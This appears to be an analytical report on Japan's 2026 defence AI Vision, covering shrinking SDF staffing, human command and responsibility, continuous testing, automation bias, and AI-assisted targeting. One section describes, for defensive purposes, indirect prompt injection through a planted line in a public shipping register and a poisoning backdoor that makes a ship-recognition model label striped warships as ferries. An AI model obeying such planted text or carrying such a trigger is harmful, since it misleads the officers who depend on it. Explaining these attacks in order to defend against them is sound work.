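The SDF would shrink by about 41 per cent by 2045, compared with about 26 per cent for the recruitment pool. To project the size of the SDF, the ministry started with the number of people who joined and resigned in fiscal 2024, reduced both in line with the young population, and added the retirements it expects. The SDF would shrink more than the pool because more people were already leaving than joining, and those losses accumulate.

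But the projection starts from 2024, which was a bad year. The SDF recruited only 9,724 people, compared with 14,187 ten years earlier, and about 5,620 resigned early. The ministry calls the projection a mechanical estimate that leaves out the effect of better pay and changes in the economy. In fiscal 2025 recruitment rose and resignations fell, though the forces still shrank to 217,701. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported from ministry documents that this was the first figure below 220,000 since at least fiscal 1981. The year's loss of roughly 2,500 was smaller than the average of about 3,600 a year that the projection implies until 2035. One year proves little, but it suggests that pay and conditions can slow the decline.

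A smaller force nevertheless seems very likely. *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), a June briefing by the Ministry of Defense, called a reduction "unavoidable" in the medium to long term. A panel at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a private think tank, proposed admitting foreigners to the SDF under certain conditions. Koizumi rejected the idea and named better pay, retirement benefits and AI as his answers, according to 三立新聞網's *自衛隊10年後恐剩18萬人！小泉進次郎仍打槍智庫提案 拒絕外國人參軍*.

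In early December, *Japan to Cut GSDF Personnel by 10,000 in 10 Years* (2026) reported a plan to cut the Ground SDF's authorised posts, many of which are empty, rather than its current staff. The Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* reported that the SDF have 247,154 posts and about 218,000 people. A lawmaker from the governing party objected that low staffing alone was no reason to cut posts, and wanted the government to improve pay instead. A senior defence official admitted that understaffed units keep going only because their members overwork.

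### The work AI removes and the work it creates

Whether AI can fill the gap depends on which people are missing. At the end of fiscal 2024, the SDF had filled 92.8 per cent of officer posts and 98.3 per cent of non-commissioned officer posts, but only 60.7 per cent of posts in the lowest ranks, who stand guard, move supplies and do much of the routine work on ships and bases. Software that compares courses of action mainly saves time for officers at headquarters, and the shortage of officers is much smaller.

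The staff shortage is therefore a much stronger argument for some AI projects than for others. Cameras that detect intruders could replace several guards on a night shift. Automatic steering and engine monitoring could let a ship sail with a smaller crew. Forecasts of which parts will fail could save mechanics unnecessary inspections, and translation software helps almost any office. Most of these jobs have clear results that people can check, so they also fit the four conditions of the 2024 policy.

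Drones are less certain to save labour. They keep people out of danger, but Ono Keishi of the ministry's research institute pointed out in August that, for now, each drone needs its own operator. Other people have to repair it, transport it and keep its radio link working. A thousand small drones could need more people than the few aircraft they replace, unless one operator can control many of them. Controlling many at once requires more autonomy, so the staff shortage creates pressure to reduce human control.

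Using AI for targeting may even increase the total workload. According to a column the Maritime SDF published in March, planners after the Cold War expected precise weapons and better intelligence to make wars more economical, but in Iran these seemed to have the opposite effect. US forces could find and hit more things, so more things became targets and the fighting intensified. Someone has to check what each additional target is, who lives nearby and whether the information is still current. If the number of proposed targets grows tenfold and the number of checkers stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention.

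AI also adds work, such as correcting databases and retraining models, for specialists whom the SDF already lack. It could still reduce the total amount of work, but neither the ministry's projection of how many people it may lose nor the March paper estimates how many people AI could replace.

In March the ministry proposed better retention, reorganisation and more outsourcing as well as technology. On 8 November Koizumi said he wanted to study a new structure that would break down the barriers between the three services, CCTV News reported, citing the Japanese broadcaster NHK. Merging three supply offices, for example, might save more posts than giving each of them an AI assistant.

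### Objections to the build-up

*Akahata*, the newspaper of a party that opposes the military build-up, criticised the August white paper for promoting an arms industry and drawing universities into military research. It accused the government of building a country that makes money from war. It also objected that the ministry praised AI for speeding up decisions but ignored Israel's use of AI to generate targets in Gaza. The newspaper wrote that the time soldiers had to decide on an attack there fell to tens of seconds, and that mistaken strikes killed or injured many civilians.

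The government replies that defence spending also helps the civilian economy, because research on satellites and other technology has uses outside the SDF. This answers part of the complaint about industry but doesn't address the omission of Gaza. That omission is the newspaper's best point, because the ministry can hardly learn to use AI safely from successful cases alone.

Meng Mingming, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News that Japan was using harmless-looking projects such as rescue and patrol robots to test technology for later weapons. He also warned of an arms race and of clashes started by an AI system's mistake. China's Foreign Ministry, quoted by Huanqiu, argued that the agreements made at the end of the Second World War forbid Japan to rearm, and accused Japan of a "new militarism".

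In response, the government wants to deter invasion. The ministry explains in the illustrated edition of the white paper that any country considering an invasion should conclude that it should not try. In October, Koizumi spoke of "deterrence by denial", meaning that Japan will not attack first but must be able to stop an attack. The ministry also points to China's forces. According to the ministry's March figures, China's published defence budget for 2026 is about 40.1 trillion yen, compared with about 8.8 trillion yen for Japan.

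Some of the Chinese objections are weak. The charge of concealment is hard to maintain when the ministry openly asks for money for attack drones. The legal argument omits the 1951 San Francisco Peace Treaty, whose signatories recognised Japan's right of self-defence, although China did not sign it. China is also building up its own AI-equipped forces.

Meng's warning about mistakes, which resembles Hinata-Yamaguchi's, is harder to dismiss. Japan may intend only to defend itself, but Chinese officers see missiles and targeting software. If both sides expect the other to decide within minutes, each has a reason to act before it is sure. Deterrence by denial reduces this danger more if it relies on air defence and weapons that can survive a first attack than if it relies on hitting distant launchers quickly.

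### The October speech and the November announcement

In his speech of 23 October, Koizumi again stressed speed, saying that Japan had to detect threats, decide and respond faster than its opponents. He said it would strengthen research on AI, cyber technology, command and control, and communications. He also announced that defence research departments, which had been divided by type of equipment, such as ships and aircraft, would be reorganised by military function. This could help AI projects, because a program that combines radar data from ships and aircraft doesn't belong in a department for either one.

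On 15 November he told reporters in Yokosuka about the coming guidelines. AI was changing rapidly, he said, and the ministry would "not hesitate" to revise its policy after only about two years. He named three pillars, which Jiji Press reported:

- Humans make the decisions and bear responsibility for the results of using AI.
- The ministry turns data into power to defend the country.
- It balances the rapid spread of AI with greater safety.

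Koizumi put human decisions first, after a year in which the ministry had argued mainly for speed.

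## 27 November 2026: what the Vision wants AI to do

The ministry published the Vision twelve days later, under the subtitle "Changing warfare, unchanging mission". According to 日本時事新聞, it kept and built on the main ideas of the 2024 policy on human involvement, data, staff and responsible use. But the Vision is more ambitious. In 2024 the ministry told its staff to find a problem first, then ask whether AI could help. It now wants to go beyond separate uses of AI and change how Japan exercises its defence power.

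小島, a freelance journalist who writes about technology and regulation, finds the 2024 policy somewhat restrained by comparison. His article quotes Koizumi explaining at the 27 November press conference that the SDF should connect their capabilities and use them fully as a single force.

The ministry's reasons include the spread of AI agents and physical AI, which can do more than answer one defined question at a time. The ministry also has in view the "data-centric warfare" that the US military and others are developing. It sums up its goals as three shifts:

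- Information leads quickly to judgement and action.
- Humans command and bear responsibility.
- The ministry chooses its AI for itself and keeps improving it.

Five principles govern how the ministry pursues these goals.

| Principle | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Humans hold judgement and responsibility | People decide, and AI supports them |
| 2. Responsible use based on law and rules | AI complies with international and Japanese law from research to operations |
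| 3. Safety, reliability, transparency and accountability | Checks continue for as long as a system is in use |
| 4. The ability to use necessary technology and data continuously and independently | The ministry can change, replace or stop an AI system by its own decision |
| 5. Start from the mission, introduce quickly and improve | The ministry begins with what a mission requires and refines the AI in use |

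### The seven areas of work

The ministry again lists seven areas, but not quite the same ones as in the 2024 policy. Target detection is no longer a separate area, and the radar tracks and satellite images that belonged to it now come under intelligence analysis. Training and international activities form a new area.

In intelligence analysis, AI would search radar tracks, satellite images, radio signals and public information together and immediately pick out changes and anomalies. It would only match up the material and narrow down what analysts have to look at. People would still make the final judgement about what an opponent intends and how the situation is developing. But if the AI discards the one satellite image in which an unknown ship lowers a small boat, an analyst may reason well and still be wrong. A complete breakdown would at least be obvious, and analysts could go back to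 searching more slowly by hand if enough of them still knew how.

In command and control, the ministry wants AI to combine and display information, set out possible courses of action and simulate them. The commander would choose among them, and could do so sooner because there would be less to read. The ministry writes that it is not aiming for a system in which AI decides. It also wants commanders to know, as far as possible, what a proposal assumes, what information it uses, how certain it is and what its limits are. For example, a proposal to send a patrol aircraft towards the ship might include a note that the latest satellite image is six hours old.

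Any competent system can display the age and origin of its data. A trustworthy account of why the model preferred one option to another is much harder to provide, because AI models' explanations do not always match how they reached their answers. The words "as far as possible" therefore allow a system that shows its sources but not its reasoning.

A headquarters also has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio links or cuts its cables. The ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes a network meant to keep command going under such disruption. In March, the ministry proposed that units that lose contact carry on with their own AI. They would be working from whatever information they had when the link broke, so two units could soon have different information about the same area of sea.

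The third area is missions that put people in danger. Drones and robots would take over tasks that SDF members now have to do themselves, such as approaching a ship that may have explosives on board. Japan's stated position against fully autonomous lethal weapons applies here too. The ministry wants missions to continue if communications fail or the AI is unavailable, and it promises to consider other means of carrying them out. An uncrewed boat could have a second radio link, a fixed route home for when both links fail, or a crewed boat waiting nearby. The crewed boat is the safest of these options but saves the least labour, because its crew has to be on duty even when it isn't needed.

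In cyber defence, AI would help to protect the ministry's networks. An attack can spread within seconds, so staff can hardly approve every countermeasure in time. Under the principle on human judgement, people set the purpose and the limits of an AI system's authority, so in practice they decide beforehand what it may do alone. For example, it might be allowed to disconnect a single laptop, since a mistake would affect only one person, but need approval to cut the link to a radar station, since a mistake there would leave a stretch of coast unwatched.

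In logistics, AI would forecast the supplies, maintenance and transport that units will need. An officer would presumably still decide what to send where, especially when two units need the same spare part. The ministry again promises to consider alternatives for when the AI or the network fails. A depot could keep a minimum stock of fuel and common parts, which ties up money but works without electricity.

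The office work includes translation, routine analysis and other administration. Staff are to judge in each case whether and how to use generative AI, taking account of cost and risk. 小島 notes that the price of using AI has been rising and that some companies find it cheaper to leave the work with people. The ministry wants staff to spend any time AI saves on policy, judgement, command, training, creative work and dealing with others.

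The Vision also calls for people who know a job well to build simple apps and prototypes for it with generative AI. A supply clerk who has filled in the same form for ten years probably knows its flaws better than an outside programmer does. A problem arises if the clerk moves to another base and nobody else understands the app. The ministry will consider using AI for sensitive information once it has protective measures in place.

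The last area combines education and training with international work such as United Nations peacekeeping, where AI would help people who speak different languages to coordinate. A mistranslated position or time could cause harm, so people would still have to read back important messages, as pilots and air traffic controllers do.

日本時事新聞 reports the commitment to consider fallbacks only for dangerous missions and logistics. Intelligence and command need them at least as much, because an enemy has good reason to attack those networks early. Such a fallback helps only when people notice that a system has stopped. An AI system that keeps running but gives wrong answers needs different precautions.

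### From the radar to the fuel depot

The ministry writes that it wants an unbroken flow in which information arrives, a person decides, units move and the rear supports them, rather than AI in more fields for its own sake. The Defense Science and Technology Board had argued similarly in April that services that each run their own operations are poorly suited to combining information from every domain quickly.

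Suppose the coastal radar picks up the unknown ship again during a crisis. The analysis system compares the track with satellite images and finds four more ships on similar courses, all heading for an island with a small SDF garrison. An analyst looks at the images and agrees that the ships probably belong together. At headquarters, the command system displays the ships and offers three responses. The commander chooses to reinforce the garrison and send two uncrewed boats to watch the approach. The order lists the units and vehicles involved, so the logistics system can work out how much fuel they need, which spare parts to pack and whether there are enough lorries. A supply officer corrects one figure and approves the rest, and the depot starts loading.

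If the systems are separate, people have to transfer the same information by hand. Someone at headquarters types the ships' positions into a second computer. The order goes to the unit, which works out what it needs and sends the depot a form. The depot then finds that another unit has already reserved the lorries.

If the analysis takes one hour and everything after it takes five, AI that cuts the analysis to five minutes reduces the total from six hours to five hours and five minutes, a saving of about 15 per cent. The remaining five hours are mostly spent waiting, retyping and asking, and the ministry can shorten them only by connecting the steps.

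The same connections also spread mistakes. An error would appear on the screens at headquarters, on the boats and at the depot, so they would seem to confirm one another. The person who used to retype the positions was slow but might have noticed that one of them was on land. A linked system needs checks to replace that person, at points where someone has the time and knowledge to object. In the example, those people are the analyst, the commander and the supply officer. The ministry has left the placement of these checks in real missions to the execution plan and its projects.

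### Testing that does not stop

Under the 2025 guideline, the last technical review comes before a system enters operational use. The principle on safety and reliability goes further, because the ministry now recognises that an AI system's performance is not fixed on the day it arrives. It calls for continuous assurance, meaning that people keep checking whether the system still works well enough. For a model that labels ships in photographs, the procedure could look like this:

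1. **Tests before use.** The ministry tries the model on photographs it has not seen before. Suppose that it labels 95 ships in 100 correctly, and the ministry accepts this.
2. **Monitoring in operation.** Staff record how often the analysts correct a label. In January the corrections double, perhaps because of snow on the decks.
3. **Periodic re-evaluation.** Even if nobody has complained, testers repeat the examination at set intervals with recent photographs. They may find that the model fails on a type of ferry that entered service last spring.
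4. **Checks at each update.** Engineers retrain the model with winter photographs and test it again before the units receive it, including on summer photographs, since a model can lose an old skill while learning a new one.
5. **Return to an earlier version.** If the new model turns out worse in service, the unit goes back to the previous one. The Japanese term is 切戻し (*kirimodoshi*), and software engineers usually call this a rollback.

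The ministry also wants to be able to trace afterwards which data and processing influenced a judgement, as far as this is technically possible and reasonable. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could use such records to find out whether the mistake came from an old database entry, the model or a hurried review. The records don't prevent the first error, but they help investigators identify what needs repair instead of blaming "the AI" in general.

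This is probably the most useful practical improvement on the earlier documents. It addresses the drone that passes every review and then changes over a year of updates. It can also detect domain shift that begins only after a system enters service.

The ministry has yet to decide several things about the procedure, including what error rate should require a unit to go back to the old version and who can order the change, possibly in the middle of an operation. The earlier model may not recognise the enemy's newest ship, which could be why the engineers updated it. A unit can also go back only if it has kept a working copy that is still compatible with the rest of its equipment.

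Fully checking every new version also conflicts somewhat with the principle on introducing AI quickly. If a supplier improves a model every month and a full check takes six weeks, the unit either falls further behind or starts skipping checks. The ministry could adjust testing to the use and its risk, as it already intends to do with human supervision. A new version of a translation tool might need an afternoon of testing, while a new version of software that proposes targets should go through the full check again.

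### Keeping the AI from being fooled

Testing finds accidental faults, but an enemy will also try to create faults deliberately. The ministry writes in its section on cyber defence that AI must not become a new weak point for the defender. It expects two kinds of attack in particular.

One kind of attack works through the information that an AI system looks up while doing its job. Suppose an AI agent searches a public shipping register to identify the unknown ship. The ship's owner has added a line to its entry telling any AI that reads it to classify the vessel as a research ship and end the search. A person would dismiss this instruction. A language model receives both its orders and the material it looks up as text, so it may follow the line as if it came from the officer. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker can do it without access to the ministry's computers,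 by adding text to a page that the agent is likely to read.

The other is tampering with data. An attacker who can reach the training photographs might add a few hundred pictures of warships with a white stripe on the funnel, all labelled as ferries. The finished model recognises ordinary warships just as well as before and passes its tests, because the testers have no photographs with the stripe. When a warship with a white stripe passes the camera months later, the model labels it a ferry. It is simpler still to tamper with data in use, for example by changing positions in a database so that the map at headquarters is wrong.

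The ministry's answer is to protect the models, the training data and the connected outside services together. This makes sense, since a well-guarded model is of little help if it reads from an unguarded register. Engineers can record where every training picture came from, check important facts against a second source, and prevent an agent from doing anything serious based on outside text. None of these precautions is complete. Filters catch many hidden instructions but not all, and restricting what an agent may do also makes it less useful.

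The plan to link the seven areas makes this protection more urgent. A hidden instruction that would produce a bad translation in a stand-alone tool could dispatch lorries in a chain that runs from a public register to the order for fuel. Going back to an earlier version helps against poisoned training data only if engineers can tell which version was still clean, so they also need the records from the testing procedure.

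### One official, and a plan still to come

The ministry has given overall responsibility to its chief digital officer, who will also serve as chief AI officer and chief data officer. A new organisation under this officer will manage data for the whole ministry. The ministry will define the organisation's exact structure and powers separately.

There is a good argument for combining the posts, since most of the AI projects depend on data that another office holds, and one official can decide what three could spend months negotiating. But that official has three jobs, and the Maritime SDF may not hand over its radar records just because someone holds the title. How well the arrangement works will depend largely on whether the official can refuse money to projects that ignore the common rules. Hinata-Yamaguchi's warning about small offices in a cautious bureaucracy also applies here, at least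 until the ministry says how many people the office will have.

The ministry also wants to bring in expertise from private companies. It mentions "forward-deployed engineers", who work alongside users and adapt the software on the spot, a practice Palantir made well known. It wants all its own personnel to understand what AI can and can't do, so that nobody avoids a useful tool because they are unsure whether they may use it.

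The offices concerned are to draw up a joint execution plan with the details. For each priority project, it has to specify the organisation in charge, a responsible person, the schedule, the resources, the measures of success and the review dates. At each milestone, the ministry will decide whether to continue, expand, change or end the project, and it wants to keep the lessons from projects that disappoint. The formal power to end a project is useful, but it will be harder to use once a service has trained its people on a system and a company has built a factory for it.

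### How the ministry will know whether it worked

The ministry writes that it will judge its efforts by whether the three shifts have taken place in actual missions and work, not by how many AI systems it has introduced. Its measures include the quality and speed of decisions, the safety and workload of SDF members, total cost, and whether units really adopt a tool. It wants to compare conditions before and after each project, not just count how often people open the program.

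In a review of its spending on AI advice and training, the ministry had already raised the question of whether that programme's measures of activity and outcome were suitable. Courses and installed programs are easy to count, and the numbers nearly always go up. The new approach is better, but it is much more demanding for the people who do the measuring.

Speed and workload are fairly easy to measure. For the ship, an exercise could show how long it takes to get from the first radar contact to the commander's decision, with and without AI. The quality of the decision is harder to measure. The SDF are not fighting a war that would show whether a choice was right, so umpires in an exercise would have to judge it, and they may disagree. If the ministry has good figures for speed and vague ones for quality, project managers will naturally work on speed.

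Before the new system arrives, the ministry also has to record how long a task takes and how often people get it wrong, so that it has a baseline for comparison. It may be too late to do this for projects already under way. 日本時事新聞 considers the general direction reasonable but says the real test is whether the execution plan puts numbers on these measures.

### No sums, and perhaps a smaller budget

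The Vision gives no sums or delivery dates and names no projects. Some projects already exist, including the decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command and an "AI Orchestrator", both in the ministry's August budget request. But the Vision does not specify which of the ministry's current projects will become priorities, or which of the seven areas comes first if there isn't enough money for all of them.

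The defence ministry may well get less money than it wanted. According to 小島, Kyodo News reported in late November that the government was working towards a defence budget of just under 60 trillion yen for the five years from fiscal 2027. The ministry had estimated that it would need 70 to 80 trillion. The shortfall would be somewhat more than 10 to 20 trillion yen, or between about a seventh and a quarter of its estimate.

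The total would still be far above the 43 trillion yen of the 2022 programme. But prices have risen and the weak yen makes imported equipment more expensive, and 小島 mentions a view that the new figure would in effect be a cut. The exchange rate also affects the cost of AI, to the extent that the ministry pays for American chips, cloud services and models in dollars.

The ministry wrote in the Vision that it has to get more from limited people, time and money, and 小島 wonders whether it already had a tighter budget in mind. Less money could speed up some uses of AI, such as translation or maintenance forecasts, if they save more than they cost within a year or two. It could also tempt the ministry to cut back on repeated tests, spare radio links and record-keeping staff, since a budget table would list a drone the same way with or without them. The government had not settled the budget total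 when Kyodo reported on it, so the ministry may have to wait for the revised security documents before putting firm sums in the execution plan.

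## What the Vision asks of humans

In its 2024 policy, the ministry wrote that AI only supports human judgement and that human involvement must be ensured. In the Vision, it writes that humans bear ultimate command and responsibility. Kyodo, in a report in The Straits Times, describes this as stronger language on human oversight. That is mostly right, although being responsible is different from being involved.

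The older sentence is weaker in Japanese than in English. In the 2024 policy, Japan's Ministry of Defense told its staff to "bear in mind" (留意すべき) that they needed to ensure human involvement, citing the civilian AI Guidelines for Business, which ask organisations to *consider* adding human judgement to that of the AI. The word "involvement" covers an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button, and arguably also the engineer who switched the system on that morning. The ministry's slides on the 2025 guideline refer to "appropriate" human involvement, which at least excludes the engineer.

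Command and responsibility are more definite than involvement because armed forces already assign both to particular people. An officer in command can give orders and be punished for bad ones. But someone can be responsible without taking part, as a ship's captain is for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep. Replacing "involvement" with "responsibility" would have made it clearer who would be held responsible, but would have required less of that person beforehand. The ministry avoided this by keeping the 2024 ideas on involvement and adding duties to them.

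Two words in the new sentence remain vague. "Ultimate" allows software to make smaller, earlier decisions, such as which of 500 radar tracks to display. "Humans" could mean the officer on watch, the commander, the official who approved the system, or all of them.

### Six duties

According to 日本時事新聞, the first principle requires people to set an AI system's purpose and the limits of its authority, know what it is doing, supervise it and intervene if necessary. People also make the decisions and answer for the results. The table applies these duties to the unknown ship, assuming that headquarters uses an AI agent that can search shipping registers and send out an uncrewed boat with a camera.

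| Duty | What it could mean | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set purpose and authority | The agent may send the boat to look, but must keep it 500 metres from the ship | Staff wrote the limits for peacetime, and nobody changes them in a crisis |
| Know what the AI is doing | The screen shows where the boat is going and which information prompted the move | The officer sees the boat turn but not why |
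| Supervise | An officer follows the agent's work throughout the watch | The same officer has four other systems to follow |
| Intervene | The officer can call the boat back | The enemy jams the link, or the officer notices too late |
| Decide | The commander chooses how to respond to the ship | The commander considers only the options on the screen |
| Answer for the result | An inquiry can establish who made each choice | Everyone involved points to somebody else |

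Different people would probably carry out these duties at different times. The staff who chose the distance of 500 metres may have done so months earlier and may never hear about the ship. If the boat frightens the ship's crew into opening fire, the choice of distance may matter more than anything the officer on watch did.

The duties also depend on one another. An officer can't intervene in something the screen doesn't show, and a commander warned ten seconds before impact has no time to use their power to decide.

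### Choosing from a short list

The ministry says it does not want AI to decide in command and control. This claim is about who makes the final choice, and it can be true even if AI strongly influences that choice.

Suppose that the software evaluates 200 possible responses to a group of ships and shows the commander three. It ranks responses by how quickly they would block the ships, so all three involve sending armed units, and waiting until daylight scores too low to be shown. The commander is free to choose among the three, but the software has already eliminated the other 197.

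Human staff also leave out many options when they bring a commander three. But the commander can ask a staff officer why waiting is not on the list, and the officer can be embarrassed by the question. The ministry's promise to show a proposal's assumptions and limits, where possible, would partly make up for losing this exchange when software draws up the list. The ministry could also require every list to include waiting and the best of the options that the software rejected.

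Exercises could show whether commanders really decide. The ministry's claim holds up if they sometimes reject the whole list and order something else. If no commander does so in a year of exercises, including some in which the umpires deliberately made all the options bad, AI is deciding in practice.

### From checking to supervising

The second of the Vision's three shifts concerns human control. The ministry wants people to set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to its use and risk, and be able to step in when necessary, instead of only checking what it produces.

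The word "only" (だけ) suggests that the ministry wants more human control. Someone who checks the finished product has little influence over how it was made, and adding duties before and during the AI's work would give people more influence. On this reading, an officer would still examine every proposed target, and would also know that the system is not allowed to propose any within a kilometre of a hospital.

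The description of the new practice does not mention humans approving individual outputs. Humans supervise and intervene when necessary, which sounds much more like a human "on the loop" than one "in the loop". A shrinking force also has a strong reason to let one officer supervise fifty drones.

The wording allows both readings. The more demanding one seems closer to what the ministry intends, since the first principle also states that people make the decisions and warns them against trusting AI too much. The sceptical reading may better describe what will happen in understaffed units. Much depends on what counts as one decision. An officer who launches fifty drones with a list of permitted targets has made a decision, but not about any particular target.

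Control through limits can still be real control, as Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows. Early press reports claimed that soldiers had only seconds to approve targets suggested by a system called Lavender. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that these reports were probably incorrect and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

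If they are right, the most important human decision was choosing a threshold. A commander who accepts every suggestion that is at least 90 per cent certain accepts in advance that up to one in ten may be wrong, even if the percentages are accurate. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent could save more civilians than giving each soldier another minute. The people who set such thresholds are senior and do it rarely, usually in secret. For the SDF, who may set them is therefore at least as important as who approves each attack.

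Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places AI in a history of weapons that take work away from their operators. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War helped to calculate when to release a bomb. In Vietnam, operators marked the target with a laser. By the late 1990s, they only had to enter coordinates. Nobody transferred responsibility to a bombsight, but it helped to hit a target that somebody had already chosen, whereas the software the ministry now wants would help to choose the target.

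### Why people trust the screen

In the first principle, the ministry names automation bias, or too much trust in a system, as a danger. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, no alarm goes off, so the officer misses an unknown ship that is visible on the radar. In an error of commission, the software labels a ferry as a landing ship, and the officer sends armed boats even though the photograph shows tourists on deck.

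People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. A rule that humans must make the final decision would not have prevented the shootdown.

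Excessive trust in automation contributed to two accidents with American Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe how an automated aid made an error that the crews didn't catch because they habitually relied on automatic settings. The habit did not originate with the crews, so correcting it required more than telling operators to be careful.

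Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Japan. Participants had to identify aircraft in a military scenario. They then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer, which let the researchers measure how much the advice swayed them.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and with how competent the adviser was said to be. The participants were members of the public, surveyed in 2023 or earlier, before many of them would have used AI at work.

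Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. Before the experiment, they considered that cadets might trust AI more than civilians do, because armies value speed and the average officer has little technical training. They also considered that cadets might trust it more sensibly, because West Point teaches them about military technology and they expect to use it when lives are at stake.

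The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust and used the algorithm's advice more appropriately. The researchers suspect that training helped but say they cannot prove it.

The study is encouraging about what training might do, but it is weak evidence of how a Japanese headquarters would perform in a crisis. The course director invited 529 cadets, and fewer than half completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The typical participant needed 12 minutes, whereas an officer on watch may have to stay alert for eight hours. A 20-year-old cadet also may not act like a colonel running a war. The civilians answered about two years before the cadets, and people learned a lot about AI in between, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

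More worryingly, older research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A plausible reason is that someone who has checked 200 correct answers in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time. Users of the ministry's AI may therefore become less likely to notice its remaining mistakes as it improves.

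### Training and cross-checking

The ministry's remedies are to train both users and supervisors, and to have them compare AI's proposals with other information and their own expertise. People are to remain able to judge for themselves. The US-led declaration on military AI also calls for training, so that personnel understand a system well enough to reduce automation bias.

The West Point study gives the ministry some reason to expect training to help, but the 2023 survey suggests that a little training might do harm. Most of the ministry's personnel will probably get only a short course, and if the curve applies to them, it could make a wary supply clerk overconfident. This is only a possibility, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. The ministry could easily check by giving trainees an identification test that includes some wrong advice,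 both before and after the course.

Deliberate errors could also keep experienced users alert. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners regularly have something to find. The SDF could similarly put false proposals into exercises and tell officers afterwards which ones they had missed. Doing this during real operations would be too dangerous, because somebody might act on a false proposal.

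Cross-checking works only if the second source is independent. If an officer compares the AI's label with a map drawn from the same database, the two will agree even if the database is wrong. The officer needs a source the AI has not used, such as a new photograph or a call to a unit that can see the place.

The experiments also suggest that officers would benefit from writing down their own view before they see the AI's. Participants answered before they saw the advice, so they had a judgement of their own to compare it with. An officer who sees "warship, 94 per cent" before looking at the picture is more likely to see a warship. Writing down a view first would also keep officers' skills in use, but it would take time, which the ministry is introducing AI to save.

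### Forty proposals an hour

Suppose that, in a war, a system proposes 40 targets an hour and one officer has to approve or reject each of them. The officer has 90 seconds per target. Suppose also that a proper check takes five minutes, because the officer has to open a recent image, see how old the database entry is and find out who lives nearby. The officer can then check only 12 targets properly in an hour, with no time left for the other 28.

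Suppose also that 98 per cent of the proposals are correct. In an eight-hour shift the system makes 320 proposals, so about six are wrong. If the officer thoroughly checks 12 an hour, chosen at random, and approves the others, the officer will catch about two of the wrong proposals and the other four will become attacks.

The numbers are not absurd, since US and Israeli forces hit about 42 targets an hour on the first day of the Iran war. Those forces had far more than one officer, and they may have selected many of the targets well before the war. But AI also reduces the number of people who handle each target. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Some of those 2,000 people would have noticed a mistake, even though most were not there to check for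 mistakes.

What would the Vision require of the officer? Approving all 40 after a glance at each would break the first principle, since people may not accept AI's proposals uncritically. The commander has three better options:

- **Add people.** Forty checks take 200 minutes, so four officers could do them in an hour, with ten minutes left over for each. Four shifts would need 16 officers.
- **Slow the system down.** The commander could limit it to 12 proposals an hour. This costs nothing in staff but gives up much of the speed for which the ministry wants the system.
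- **Sort by risk.** If 30 of the 40 targets are drones over open water, the officer could approve them in groups within ten minutes and spend five minutes on each of the ten targets on land.

Sorting by risk fits the second shift best, and it is sensible for drones over the sea. But if the software does the sorting, it may class a school as an easy case because an old database lists it as part of a barracks, and the school may never get the five-minute check that would have saved it. It would be safer to treat every target on land as difficult, whatever the database shows.

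International humanitarian law also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A five-minute check is not feasible if a missile will hit a commander's ship in two minutes, but it is feasible if the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. With the warehouse, it is hard to see how the commander could justify skipping the check merely because the software had already produced the next proposal.

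The Vision does not require the number of proposals to match the number of people who can check them. The execution plan could include such a requirement, at least for targets near civilians. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry has decided to count human checking and correction as part of a system's total cost, which makes this slightly easier. Those 16 officers would then appear in the budget beside the software. But the ministry also concluded, according to *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, that the SDF must not fall behind the speed of American decisions, which works against such a requirement.

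### The school in Minab

Critics of the ministry's plans cite the strike on the primary school in Minab more often than any other case. In September, CCTV News reported that the American system Japan intends to introduce had already bombed a primary school in Iran by mistake. It gave no evidence and did not name the system. Its wording also makes it sound as if the software carried out the attack by itself.

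If the accounts of outdated databases, shortened reviews and staff cuts are right, the AI passed on an old mistake, and the people who should have caught it had too little time, too few colleagues or too little suspicion.

Outdated information can cause deadly mistakes without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had relied on outdated maps. Maven therefore can't be the whole explanation for Minab. But a faster system gives people less time to check each old entry, and a clean, modern display may make the entry look newer than it is. Of the six duties, the failure seems to have been mainly in knowing and supervising. Having someone who could cancel the strike didn't help if that person had no reason to doubt the target.

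Yamazoe Taku, a Communist member of the upper house, raised the strike in a committee on 1 December. According to his party's newspaper, *Akahata*, he complained that ministry documents praised Maven for enabling rapid attacks, while the press was blaming overreliance on it for the strike on the school. He asked whether the ministry was ignoring this danger.

He also objected to a passage on how AI had helped locate senior Iranian officials for targeted killing, and asked whether the ministry approved of such pre-emptive attacks. The head of its defence policy bureau replied that the passage was not an assessment under international law. That is a reasonable defence of a military study, which can describe a method without approving of it. The defence is weaker if the ministry then uses the study to justify buying similar software for SDF commanders, because those commanders will have to judge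 whether an attack is legal.

### Who answers when it goes wrong

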